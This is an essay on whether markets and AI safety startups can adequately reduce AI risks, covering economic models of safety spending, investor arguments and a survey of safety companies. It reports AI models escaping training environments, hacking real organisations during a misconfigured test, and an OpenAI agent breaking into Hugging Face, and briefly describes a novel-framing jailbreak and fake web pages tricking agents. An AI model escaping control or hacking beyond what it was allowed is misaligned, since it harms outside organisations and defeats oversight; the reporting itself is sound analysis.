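# Can entrepreneurial markets solve the risks posed by AI?

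## What would it mean for markets to handle AI risks adequately?

The most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models come from frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many other businesses, called downstream firms, build products on those models. The models can write software and answer scientific questions, but they can also do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Some founders and investors expect private companies to reduce these dangers because customers will pay them to. Critics reply that customers pay to protect themselves but not other people.

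Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that can read account records. A cleverly worded question might get it to reveal another customer's records, so the bank buys a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it. The seller earns a fee, the bank avoids a scandal, and the account holders keep their privacy.

If the model underneath the chatbot could also guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the bank's filter would not prevent it, and the bank would have little reason to buy one that did. The people the weapon might kill have good reason to want a safeguard, but they are not part of any sale in which they could ask for one, so they depend on the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The hard part of the dispute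 is whether developers will do enough of this when no customer is paying for it.

### Making money, reducing some risks, reducing enough

People who say that markets will make AI safe may mean that safety companies can make money, that their products reduce some risks, or that markets will reduce all serious risks enough. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. If buyers cannot tell whether a safety product works, it can sell well without reducing any risk. A product can also prevent data leaks perfectly without reducing the risk from weapons.

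The more careful advocates of AI safety companies recognize that these companies can be useful even if markets fall well short of handling AI risks adequately. Geoff Ralston, who runs a venture fund for companies that sell AI safety products, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that such companies must become profitable because philanthropy and regulation alone will not spread safety widely enough. Ralston also concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from AI systems with the wrong goals. Mawby and Landes (2026) go further in *AI safety needs startups*, writing, "Markets are terrible at pricing safety." They still urge people to found companies, because charities lack the money, customer feedback and distribution to get safety tools into use.

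Others are less careful. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* predicts that the profit motive will do more for safety than altruism ever could, and cites cybersecurity as the precedent. That may be true, but the profit motive could do more than altruism and still do far too little. Ralston puts the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion, which is good evidence that people will pay for security but doesn't show how much harm from breaches remains or who bears it.

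Whether markets can solve AI risks therefore depends on the claim that they reduce all serious risks enough, and "enough" needs a definition.

### How much safety is enough

By the usual economic standard, spending on AI safety is adequate if it continues until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and it must count harm to everyone affected, including people who bought nothing. Zero risk would be the wrong standard, because any AI system in use carries some risk.

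Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $10 million, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The company that runs the system would bear half of the damage, through lost sales and compensation, and strangers would bear the other half. The company can take three precautions, each costing $15,000 a year.

| Precaution | Yearly chance of accident falls to | Expected harm prevented | Company's half of that |
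|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 0.40% | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Monitoring during use | 0.15% | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| A further outside audit | 0.10% | $5,000 | $2,500 |

Testing and monitoring are both worth their price, and the audit is not. But monitoring saves the company only $12,500 of its own money, less than monitoring costs, so a profit-minded company will buy only testing. That leaves $40,000 of expected harm a year, when the right level would be $15,000. The market falls short even though the company isn't reckless and the testing it bought works.

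Spending too much on precautions is also a mistake. The yearly cost of the precautions plus the remaining harm is $45,000 with two precautions but $55,000 with all three, the same as with testing alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard result from computer security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often far less. This ceiling is lower for a company that counts only its own losses.

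The gap can become much wider when the harms are very large. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, imagines an event that would do $5 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Eliminating this risk is worth $500 million to society. But a company that goes bankrupt at $400 billion can lose no more than that, so eliminating the risk is worth only $40 million to the company. If each further cut in the risk costs more than the last, as Baker assumes, the company would spend only $13.3 million, leaving more than $100 million of expected harm to society. Society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how cheap the missing safety might be, since spending about $22 million more would remove most of the remaining harm.

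The economist Charles Jones applies the same marginal rule to the largest harm of all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average output. What society should actually spend depends also on how much safety the money buys:

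s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values (0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V), the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

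Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a much higher figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the danger, even if it is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, believes. They note that actual spending on safety and alignment research is close to zero percent of GDP. But nobody knows how to eliminate the danger entirely, so Jones's figure is the better guide because it allows for spending that may not work well. In Jones's model, spending nothing can be right when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Anyone who thinks present spending is adequate should probably be defending one of those two assumptions.

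The weak spot in the dollar test is the probability. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, notes that insurers can price a house fire because long records put the yearly chance at about 1 in 300. No such record exists for extinction. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use a different standard: the risks should be at levels most people would tolerate, and the evidence behind the risk estimates should also be acceptable. This evidence requirement is worth adding to the dollar test, because without it a company that has not looked for a danger will estimate its expected harm at zero and judge its spending adequate.

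### Why companies stop early, and what pushes them on

Externalities are one of the main reasons private spending falls short. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI tools that produce fake intimate images of real people. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the price of the tool does not reflect.

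Much published safety research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. For example, researchers have found that filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning about biological threats. Once that finding is published, every developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the research to others.

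Information asymmetry means the seller knows more than the buyer about a product's quality. For example, an AI developer knows which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, but a hospital choosing between two models mostly does not.

Externalities and secrets are common in other industries too, yet most of what people buy is tolerably safe. Askell and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of incentives. Customers avoid or pay less for products they believe are dangerous, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Liability law makes companies compensate people they injure. Regulation imposes requirements before anyone gets hurt. In a well-functioning market where companies and customers both knew exactly what harm to expect, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in product safety.

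Customer pressure, legal liability and regulation all look weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor plan if an accident might be irreversible. Courts cannot collect more than a company has. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another. In 2019, Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some safety practices, though most practices remained voluntary.

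Competition may push safety spending down further where being first is valuable. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Their analysis assumes, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. The researchers do not believe this, and point out that employees at technology companies have shown they care a good deal about what their products do.

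"The market" can therefore mean different things. An enthusiast who counts courts and safety rules as part of the market and a critic who counts only customers may disagree mostly about the word. The strong claim is that, under current law, customers will get companies to spend enough on safety. A milder claim is that markets would handle the risks adequately if the law made companies pay for the harm they cause. The milder claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves much of the work to legislators.

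### Who bears the harm

In judging what a market will do about a risk, who gets hurt matters more than the cause, because it largely determines who has a reason to pay for prevention. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, which is of limited help here because the same cause can lead to very different harms. A malfunction can mean that a travel agency has to apologize or that a region loses its electricity.

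Markets should do best with AI risks whose harm falls on the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking. Such advice would hurt the agency's reputation, so the agency will train the model further or pay its supplier to do so. Even here, Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophes.

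Other harm falls on identifiable third parties. When a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction hurts the defendant, not the court. The victims had no say in the purchase, but they can sometimes sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), argues that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, works well where harm is concentrated but badly for something like air pollution, where everyone is a victim and a tax may do better.

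The remaining harm falls on more or less everyone. It ranges from diffuse harm, such as a gradual loss of trust in anything online, to catastrophe. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help to spread something worse. No AI company could pay damages on that scale. Damages would be meaningless after extinction, and most of the people with something at stake are not yet born. Leigh observes that they cannot buy safety, insure themselves or sue.

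Developers would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, but that may not be enough to deter them from deploying dangerous systems. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons. A developer's personal gain from deploying a system can outweigh the personal harm they expect from a small added risk of extinction, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future. A developer who expects a rival to deploy a similar system anyway will also think that holding back does very little to reduce the risk.

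Law can move the boundaries between these groups. A leak from the bank's chatbot hurts the account holders first. It also hurts the bank because account holders can leave, sue or complain to a regulator, so the bank buys the filter. If they could do none of those things, the same leak would do the bank almost no harm, and the bank would not buy the filter.

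## Why do some founders and investors expect startups to make AI safer?

Founders and investors who back AI safety startups think the bank with the leaky chatbot is typical. In their view, companies hold back from using AI because they fear it will leak secrets, invent facts or embarrass them, and they will pay someone to remove that fear. They expect startups to compete for that money and the products that work to spread, even to customers who have never thought about AI safety.

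Suppose a hospital could save $1 million a year by having an AI model summarise patient records, but expects the model's mistakes to cost it $1.2 million a year in lawsuits and extra work, so it doesn't use the model. Then a startup offers software for $200,000 a year that catches most of the mistakes and cuts their expected cost to $300,000 a year. The hospital would now be $500,000 a year better off with AI than without it, so it buys both the model and the checker. Other founders notice the sale and try to build a better checker, all without a new law or a grant.

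It is hard to say how much fear holds back the use of AI. Ralston argues that safety creates trust, that progress depends on trust, and that AI's advance will stall unless someone reduces the risks, but gives no figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value out of AI, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If fear explained most of that gap, the market for reassurance would be very large, but habit, cost and a shortage of trained staff could explain it just as well. Consumers took up chatbots that still produced made-up facts, so fear probably matters more to hospitals and banks than to the general public.

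Lukas Petersson argues in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that AI safety is thousands of smaller problems, and that people will pay to have each one solved once it starts to cause them trouble. Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which went through the startup programme Y Combinator and sells mainly to researchers. Petersson acknowledges that the customers are often researchers or governments, that there are not many of them, and that it is hard to find out whether anyone wants the product because the worst problems lie in the future. Petersson also tells founders who have no passion for AI safety that they can probably find better business ideas elsewhere. If that is right, the profit motive alone will not attract enough founders to the field.

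Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make a similar admission in their essay for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. They note that people could pay online from the 1990s, but nobody made it really easy for software developers to add payments to a website until Stripe appeared in 2010. A profitable gap can stay open for years until someone decides to fill it. Mawby and Landes, one of whom is building a safety company, offer this as encouragement to founders, but it also means that demand for safety does not guarantee timely supply.

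The best argument these founders and investors make for products is that they require less persuasion than research does. A researcher who publishes a paper has to hope that executives will understand it and believe in the danger, whereas a company buying a monitoring tool only has to decide whether it is worth the price. Large organisations make such decisions every day.

Faster adoption, which Ralston counts as a benefit, does help the hospital, but it can also harm patients. The hospital did not use AI before the checker went on sale, so if the remaining mistakes also do $50,000 of harm a year to patients who can't sue, that harm is new. Safety products can therefore make each use of AI safer and still increase the total harm, because they make more uses worthwhile. People who think fear usefully slows the adoption of a technology that nobody fully controls will like the startup argument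 much less than Ralston does.

### Revenue as a test

BlueDot's essay calls revenue a reality check. A research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers that its work matters, while a company must persuade the people who would use the work. A company with a bad idea runs out of money and visibly fails, whereas research that nobody adopts is forgotten without a clear failure. Mawby and Landes also see some merit in startups drifting from their original mission, since the mission may have been a poor one.

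Market feedback works well for products that fail often and visibly. If a bank's chatbot filter lets through two bad answers a week, the bank will find out and complain. But a tool meant to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control might go years without facing a real attempt, and in the meantime its sales would depend on whether buyers believed it worked. Bankruptcy is also hard to interpret, because the product may have been useless or may have protected people who weren't paying for it. Mawby and Landes accept that plenty of valuable work has no business customer today, and they want nonprofits to make the longer-term bets.

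### Venture capital and philanthropy

Startups can raise much more money than AI safety charities. BlueDot estimates that venture capitalists invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025. It says one startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit secured just over $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025. Companies can also offer early employees shares, which charities can't. And a charity with two or three big donors loses much of its funding if one withdraws, whereas a startup with a good business case can go to another investor.

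But the $190 billion is funding for AI, not for AI safety. Flapping Airplanes works on training models with less data. An investor who put $180 million into that has not shown that they would put as much into a company that audits models.

An older comparison has the opposite flaw. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, by the AI safety research organisation Apart, compared $67 billion a year of AI investment with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include a good deal of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and Apart agreed. The true gap is therefore smaller than the difference between the two figures, at least for the kinds of safety that customers want anyway.

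Taking venture capital also means sharing ownership of the company with investors. Apart advises founders to take investment late, keep control of the company and avoid growing fast until their financial incentives match their safety goals, because investors invest for profit. Petersson agrees that growing quickly may mean giving votes to people who put profit first, but would accept some of this risk to gain more influence. That seems reasonable if the company's safest product is also its best seller. If it isn't, the founder needs enough votes to choose the safer product.

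### Access to the places where AI is used

Most AI use happens outside the companies that train the models, in businesses, government offices and consumer apps. BlueDot's essay compares this with card payments, which pass through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank. Looking for fraud only at the bank would be silly, even though the bank releases the money. A request to an AI model likewise passes through several companies' software, and an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, may go through several more services before its action has any effect. Checks can be added at each of these steps. A startup that runs one of these services also sees new kinds of attack early, which an outside researcher may not.

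The comparison works well for leaks, fraud and everyday misuse, but less well for dangers that arise before a model reaches any customer. In the summer of 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks. A startup that screens a bank's chatbot could not have stopped them. One that sold monitoring software to OpenAI might have, but only if OpenAI had bought it and installed it in the right place. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can also leave out such checks.

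### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a different answer to the person who leaves the checks out: make the rest of the world harder to attack. He calls the idea d/acc and set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours dates to late 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, instead of speeding up everything. Cleaner indoor air, for example, reduces the spread of a germ whether it came from nature, a careless laboratory or a terrorist using a chatbot.

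The startup world has taken up this idea. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, has run a programme called def/acc. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston writes that his fund also wants to back defensive products, including better information security, tools for spotting disinformation and early warning of new pathogens.

Defensive technologies are attractive because they don't require every AI developer to be careful, but it is hard to find customers for them. A company will pay to secure its own network because it keeps most of the benefit. Early warning of a pandemic is a public good, so the likely buyer is a government. Buterin does not expect private investment to be enough. His follow-up essay, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), discusses regulation and the funding of public goods as part of d/acc. Coinlive's summary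 lists two further proposals: legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism built into AI hardware. So d/acc is an argument about which technologies to build first, but Buterin also wants a way to slow AI development in case those technologies come too late.

### The case for no new regulation

Some of the most powerful people in the industry think companies will be careful enough without new rules. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, told a San Francisco conference in September 2026 that AI needs no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). According to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026), Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and thinks existing laws can deal with AI. He also thinks a company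 that doubts its product should hold it back until it is confident, and that market forces already give it reason to. Infobae adds that Nvidia's growth depends on continued sales of AI systems, which further regulation might slow.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said much the same that day. He argued that people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, so developers have a strong incentive to make models that behave. As evidence, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. The incentive is real, but it is to please users, and a user planning a cyberattack also wants an agent that does what it is asked.

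Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a more careful argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), a response to reports that the US government might require official approval of new models, much as it does for drugs. A trial can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model meets a nearly endless variety of requests, and even its developers cannot predict all its failures. Lyons argues that a government certificate would give false comfort, and that the cost of getting one would fall hardest on startups. Lyons prefers what happened with Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved able to find and exploit security holes across the digital economy. Although no law required it, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave a small group of companies access so that they could strengthen their defences.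 Where companies fail to restrain themselves, Lyons expects lawsuits to make them pay for the harm, and the industry to learn from each case what to avoid.

Others would rely mainly on existing law. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the venture capital firm a16z says audits and mandatory disclosures burden startups more than their richer rivals. It would rather use existing law to punish harmful uses of AI than create new rules for developing it. In *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that most supposedly new AI harms are old legal problems. Biased hiring software, for instance, is covered by discrimination law.

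Lyons is right that approval before release would be slow, costly and imperfect. But customers are supposed to put pressure on developers, and if developers cannot predict how their own models will fail, their customers can't either. The Mythos decision was also one company's choice, and the next company to build such a model can choose differently. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, agrees in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that AI companies should pay for the damage they do, but sees no reason why that should rule out regulation. He thinks liability is of little use without rules suited to AI. That goes too far, since people can already sue under ordinary law, but a country can have both liability and regulation, as it does for cars and planes.

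### Aviation, cybersecurity and seat belts

Advocates of safety startups often appeal to history. Ralston's first example is flying. About five billion passengers a year board planes without a second thought, thanks to decades of innovation and meticulous work. Airlines and manufacturers did much of that work, and had good reason to, since a crash kills customers and destroys an expensive plane. But the US government was involved almost from the start. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, it began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating crashes. Aviation leaders had pressed for the law because they believed that commercial flying could not reach its potential without federal safety standards. Ralston is therefore right that fear can hold back a technology, but in this case the industry asked for regulation to overcome it.

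Later improvements in air safety often needed both private companies and government. In the late 1960s Donald Bateman, an engineer at a private company, developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Some airlines bought it voluntarily. The United States required it on large airliners in the mid-1970s, after a crash near Washington killed 92 people. Public investigators also publish their findings, so airlines can learn from each other's accidents.

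In cybersecurity, Ralston's closer parallel, companies did more on their own. Businesses bought firewalls and antivirus software because attacks cost them money. In 2004 the big payment card companies agreed on a common security standard, which shops had to meet if they wanted to take cards. This is a serious point in favour of markets, because a private rule bound many businesses that might otherwise have skimped on security. But companies could often keep quiet about stolen customer data until 2003, when a California law began to require them to tell the people affected. Every other state eventually passed a similar law. New York went further, with minimum standards and transparency requirements. Alex Bores, a state legislator arguing for an AI safety bill, offers New York's rules as a model in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Some sales of security products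 therefore come from customers who are obeying a law or avoiding the embarrassment of a disclosure it requires. Security products can also cause harm. A failure at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 disrupted thousands of flights.

The early history of the seat belt, BlueDot's favourite example, counts against treating revenue as a test of usefulness. Ford offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign. According to law professor Yonathan Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the belts gave Ford no advantage over its rivals, and it scaled the campaign back. Judged by sales, seat belts would have seemed a bad idea. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let other carmakers use the design for free. Mawby and Landes say this cost Volvo market share, while Arbel says it paid off by making Volvo one of the best-known car brands in the world. Neither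 account gives sales figures. The often-repeated estimate that the three-point belt has saved a million lives comes from Volvo.

Volvo introduced its seat belt design nine years before US law required belts in new cars, but laws put the design in every car and got most people to wear it. In the early 1980s, only about one in seven Americans wore a seat belt. New York passed the first state law requiring seat belt use in 1984, other states followed, and now about nine in ten people wear one.

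BlueDot's essay gives other examples that depended less on government. WhatsApp gave billions of people encrypted messages, and Apple put fingerprint data on a separate chip, which led to clashes with the US government rather than help from it. Most of the examples, including these two, protect the company's own customers. Levi Strauss, however, made its suppliers meet minimum standards for factory workers, sometimes in countries where the law did not require them. Mawby and Landes say that all their examples took a large company's resources, expertise and credibility. A startup would therefore have to become large first, or sell its invention to a large company.

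They offer a better reason for founding startups, which is that governments can more easily require a safety measure if companies can already buy it. The seat belt and Bateman's warning device are good examples. A startup that sells only a few copies of a good product may still do a lot of good if a regulator later makes everyone use it.

### The limits that advocates accept

Ralston's list of dangers that profit alone is unlikely to address includes AI systems with the wrong goals, governments using AI surveillance to make their power permanent, and societies breaking down because people no longer agree on what is real. For these, Ralston wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. Surveillance is the clearest case, because the government is the customer, and it will not buy a product that protects citizens from its surveillance.

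Mawby and Landes grant that markets price safety badly. They also concede that the need for revenue can push a safety startup toward whatever sells, and that companies have reason to keep useful discoveries secret. They reply that nonprofits and universities have bad incentives too, such as pleasing grantmakers and chasing prestigious publications, and that a secret discovery is no worse than one nobody makes. The second reply holds only if startups add people to the field. If startups hire researchers who would otherwise have published the same work, the public loses access to it.

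Ralston's fund would still like to back companies that make advanced models easier to understand and keep the models' goals in line with human interests. If such a tool worked, it would directly address the gravest danger on the list. But for the most capable models, its customers would be the few companies that train them, and those companies have their own researchers working on the same problem.

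## What do AI safety companies sell, and who buys it?

AI safety companies sell mainly to two groups. Frontier developers pay them to look for dangers in new models before release, and ordinary businesses pay for protection when their staff or customers use those models. The businesses are mostly protecting themselves, but the developers sometimes pay to prevent harm to strangers, which is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

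### Testing before release

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, means attacking a model to find out how it fails. A tester might ask for help with a crime, get a refusal, and then present the same request as a scene in a novel. If the trick works, the developer can train the model to resist it or add a filter that catches it.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, which collects such tricks through a public contest. The company uses records of the attacks to train an automated attacker, which customers can run whenever they update their software. Gray Swan (2026) reports more than 15,000 contestants and over 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It raised $40 million in May 2026.

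Alice started in 2018 as ActiveFence, which tracked fraud and extremism online, and now uses its collection of real attacks to test AI models for developers. It raised $140 million in August 2026. Alice (2026) says it works with 8 of the 10 leading developers and is close to $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. But it still protects large online platforms, and it does not say how much of the revenue comes from AI.

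Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 staff, tests whether models can hack. According to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it puts a model on computers that should have no internet connection, gives it a target and tells it to do whatever it takes to break in. Some tasks are impossible, and in those cases Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. The scores help Irregular judge how useful the model would be to a real hacker, and it recommends safeguards to the developer.

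In 2026 a safety product harmed outsiders when a mistake in Irregular's setup left some of these tests connected to the internet. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI's model attacked a website that had the same name as its fictional target. Irregular says it has fixed the mistake.

Governments buy tests too. British police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to check the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory hired a private company to help, as Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Interviewees in that study wanted outside testers because they lacked skilled staff and valued an independent check. But secrecy prevents police forces from telling the whole market what they need, so they tend to return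 to a few companies that already have security clearance.

### Filters and control of workplace agents

A model that passes its tests can still go wrong in use, so many of the same companies also sell filters. Gray Swan's filter lets each customer write its own rules and blocks answers and actions that break them. A pharmacy, for example, might allow general questions about a medicine but forbid advice on changing the dose.

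WitnessAI sells similar monitoring to large companies. It raised $58 million in early 2026 and reported that its recurring revenue had grown more than 500% in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M*. Without a starting figure, that could mean growth from $1 million to $6 million or from $10 million to $60 million. One of its investors, the actor Ashton Kutcher, said doubt was the main thing keeping businesses from adopting AI. Ralston makes the same argument, and both have invested in companies that sell products meant to reduce that doubt.

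AI agents create a newer problem for employers. An agent often works with an employee's login, so when it does something dangerous, ordinary security software treats the action as the employee's own. Vero sells software that monitors agents and blocks actions such as reading passwords they don't need. It raised $11 million in November 2026 and says several Fortune 500 companies use its software. Its rivals include Zenity, which raised $125 million in August, Pluto, which raised $42 million in October, and Bay, which raised $50 million in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*).

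Dante sells software that assigns responsibility for a company's AI agents. It finds the agents running in the company, including unapproved ones, records what each one did, and gives each a named human owner. Dante says its tests showed that fake web pages could trick agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI into tasks they would normally refuse. The company raised $10 million in November 2026, when its first customers were only beginning to pay (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*).

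### Looking inside models and proving code correct

Tests show what a model does but often not why. Interpretability research looks for the reasons by studying the network's inner workings. Goodfire looks for internal patterns that accompany a behaviour, such as making up facts, and uses them to discourage that behaviour in training. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that this halved the number of facts one language model made up. The same post announced a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

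Goodfire may have been worth far more by November 2026. After security breaches that summer, OpenAI's staff struggled to understand what their models had done. OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. So frontier developers may pay a great deal for outside help, even though they have their own interpretability researchers.

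Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee about something narrower. A test covers the cases that someone thought to try, while a formal proof covers every case. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, describes how the London startup Sequent makes such proofs cheaper:

1. An engineer states a rule in ordinary language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance".
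2. An AI system searches for a proof that the code always obeys the rule.
3. A separate program, which uses no AI, checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails.

Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2023 attackers drained more than $60 million from Curve and other projects through a flaw that Sequent's chief executive had accidentally introduced into a programming tool two years earlier. Sequent has proved that users of one type of Curve's pools cannot take more than a set limit from depositors. The company has raised just $2.2 million. Its method works for rules that people can state exactly, but nobody knows how to state a rule like "never help anyone make a weapon" exactly enough to apply the method to a language model.

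### Defences against cyber and biological attack

Some companies sell protection against other people's AI. Corma, which makes AI agents for cyber-defence, raised $125 million in November 2026, according to the German magazine Dr. Web. An attack would cost its customers money, so they have a reason to buy.

OpenAI is giving some of this protection away. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to providing essential services with AI tools, training and technical aid to defend themselves, starting in the United States. That is about seven times what Alice raised the month before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI had been under pressure since July, when one of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

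Biological defence has fewer private customers. One important safeguard is order screening, in which companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the genes of dangerous germs and refuse suspicious orders. An honest customer gains nothing from the check and may have to wait longer. Even so, several of the largest DNA makers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when they formed a consortium for the purpose.

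### How big the market is

AI assurance is evidence, usually from testing or audit, that an AI system behaves as claimed. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology department, DSIT, counts 524 firms that supply assurance in the country and estimates that they contribute £1.01 billion to the economy. That figure is gross value added, roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other businesses for supplies, so the firms' revenue was higher. The consultancy Frontier Economics made the estimates. DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders and interviewed 30.

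Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. They account for £360 million of the total, and most are small. The other 440 are AI developers, companies that mainly do something else, and a few that assure AI systems in-house. An earlier government study, in 2023, found only 17 specialists. The number has grown, although the two studies may not have counted in the same way.

DSIT projected that the sector could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, up from £1.01 billion in 2024, if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. That is about 18% a year. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible figure to £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year and assumes that the country removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. The second figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast. The roadmap also says that independent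 firms make up a fairly small part of the market and that the quality of what they sell is unclear.

Buyers with the most expertise often do the work themselves. Karner and colleagues found that British intelligence agencies started using AI before much of an assurance market existed, so they built their own checks and still buy little from outside. One agency, GCHQ, has published its tool for keeping track of models for anyone to use.

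### Who would have borne the harm

If critics of the market are right, we should expect most of the money to go to products that protect the buyer. The table compares who pays for each product with who would be hurt first without it.

| Product | Who pays | Harm it should prevent | Who would bear the harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitors (Gray Swan, WitnessAI) | Businesses that use AI | Leaks and answers that break company rules | The business and its customers |
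| Control of workplace agents (Vero, Dante) | Employers | Stolen passwords, unauthorised actions | The employer |
| Cyber-defence agents (Corma) | Businesses | Break-ins | The business and its customers |
| Proofs about code (Sequent) | A cryptocurrency exchange | Theft of deposits | Depositors |
| Interpretability (Goodfire) | Companies and institutes that build models | Made-up facts, unexplained behaviour | The builder, users and sometimes outsiders |
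| Tests for misuse (Alice, Gray Swan) | Frontier developers | Help with crime, harmful content | Mostly outsiders |
| Tests of hacking ability (Irregular) | Frontier developers | Cyberattacks that use the model | The organisations attacked |
| Tests of facial recognition | Police | False matches | People wrongly identified |
| Help for essential services | OpenAI | Cyberattacks | The services and the public |
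| Screening of DNA orders | DNA makers | A dangerous germ made to order | Potentially everyone |

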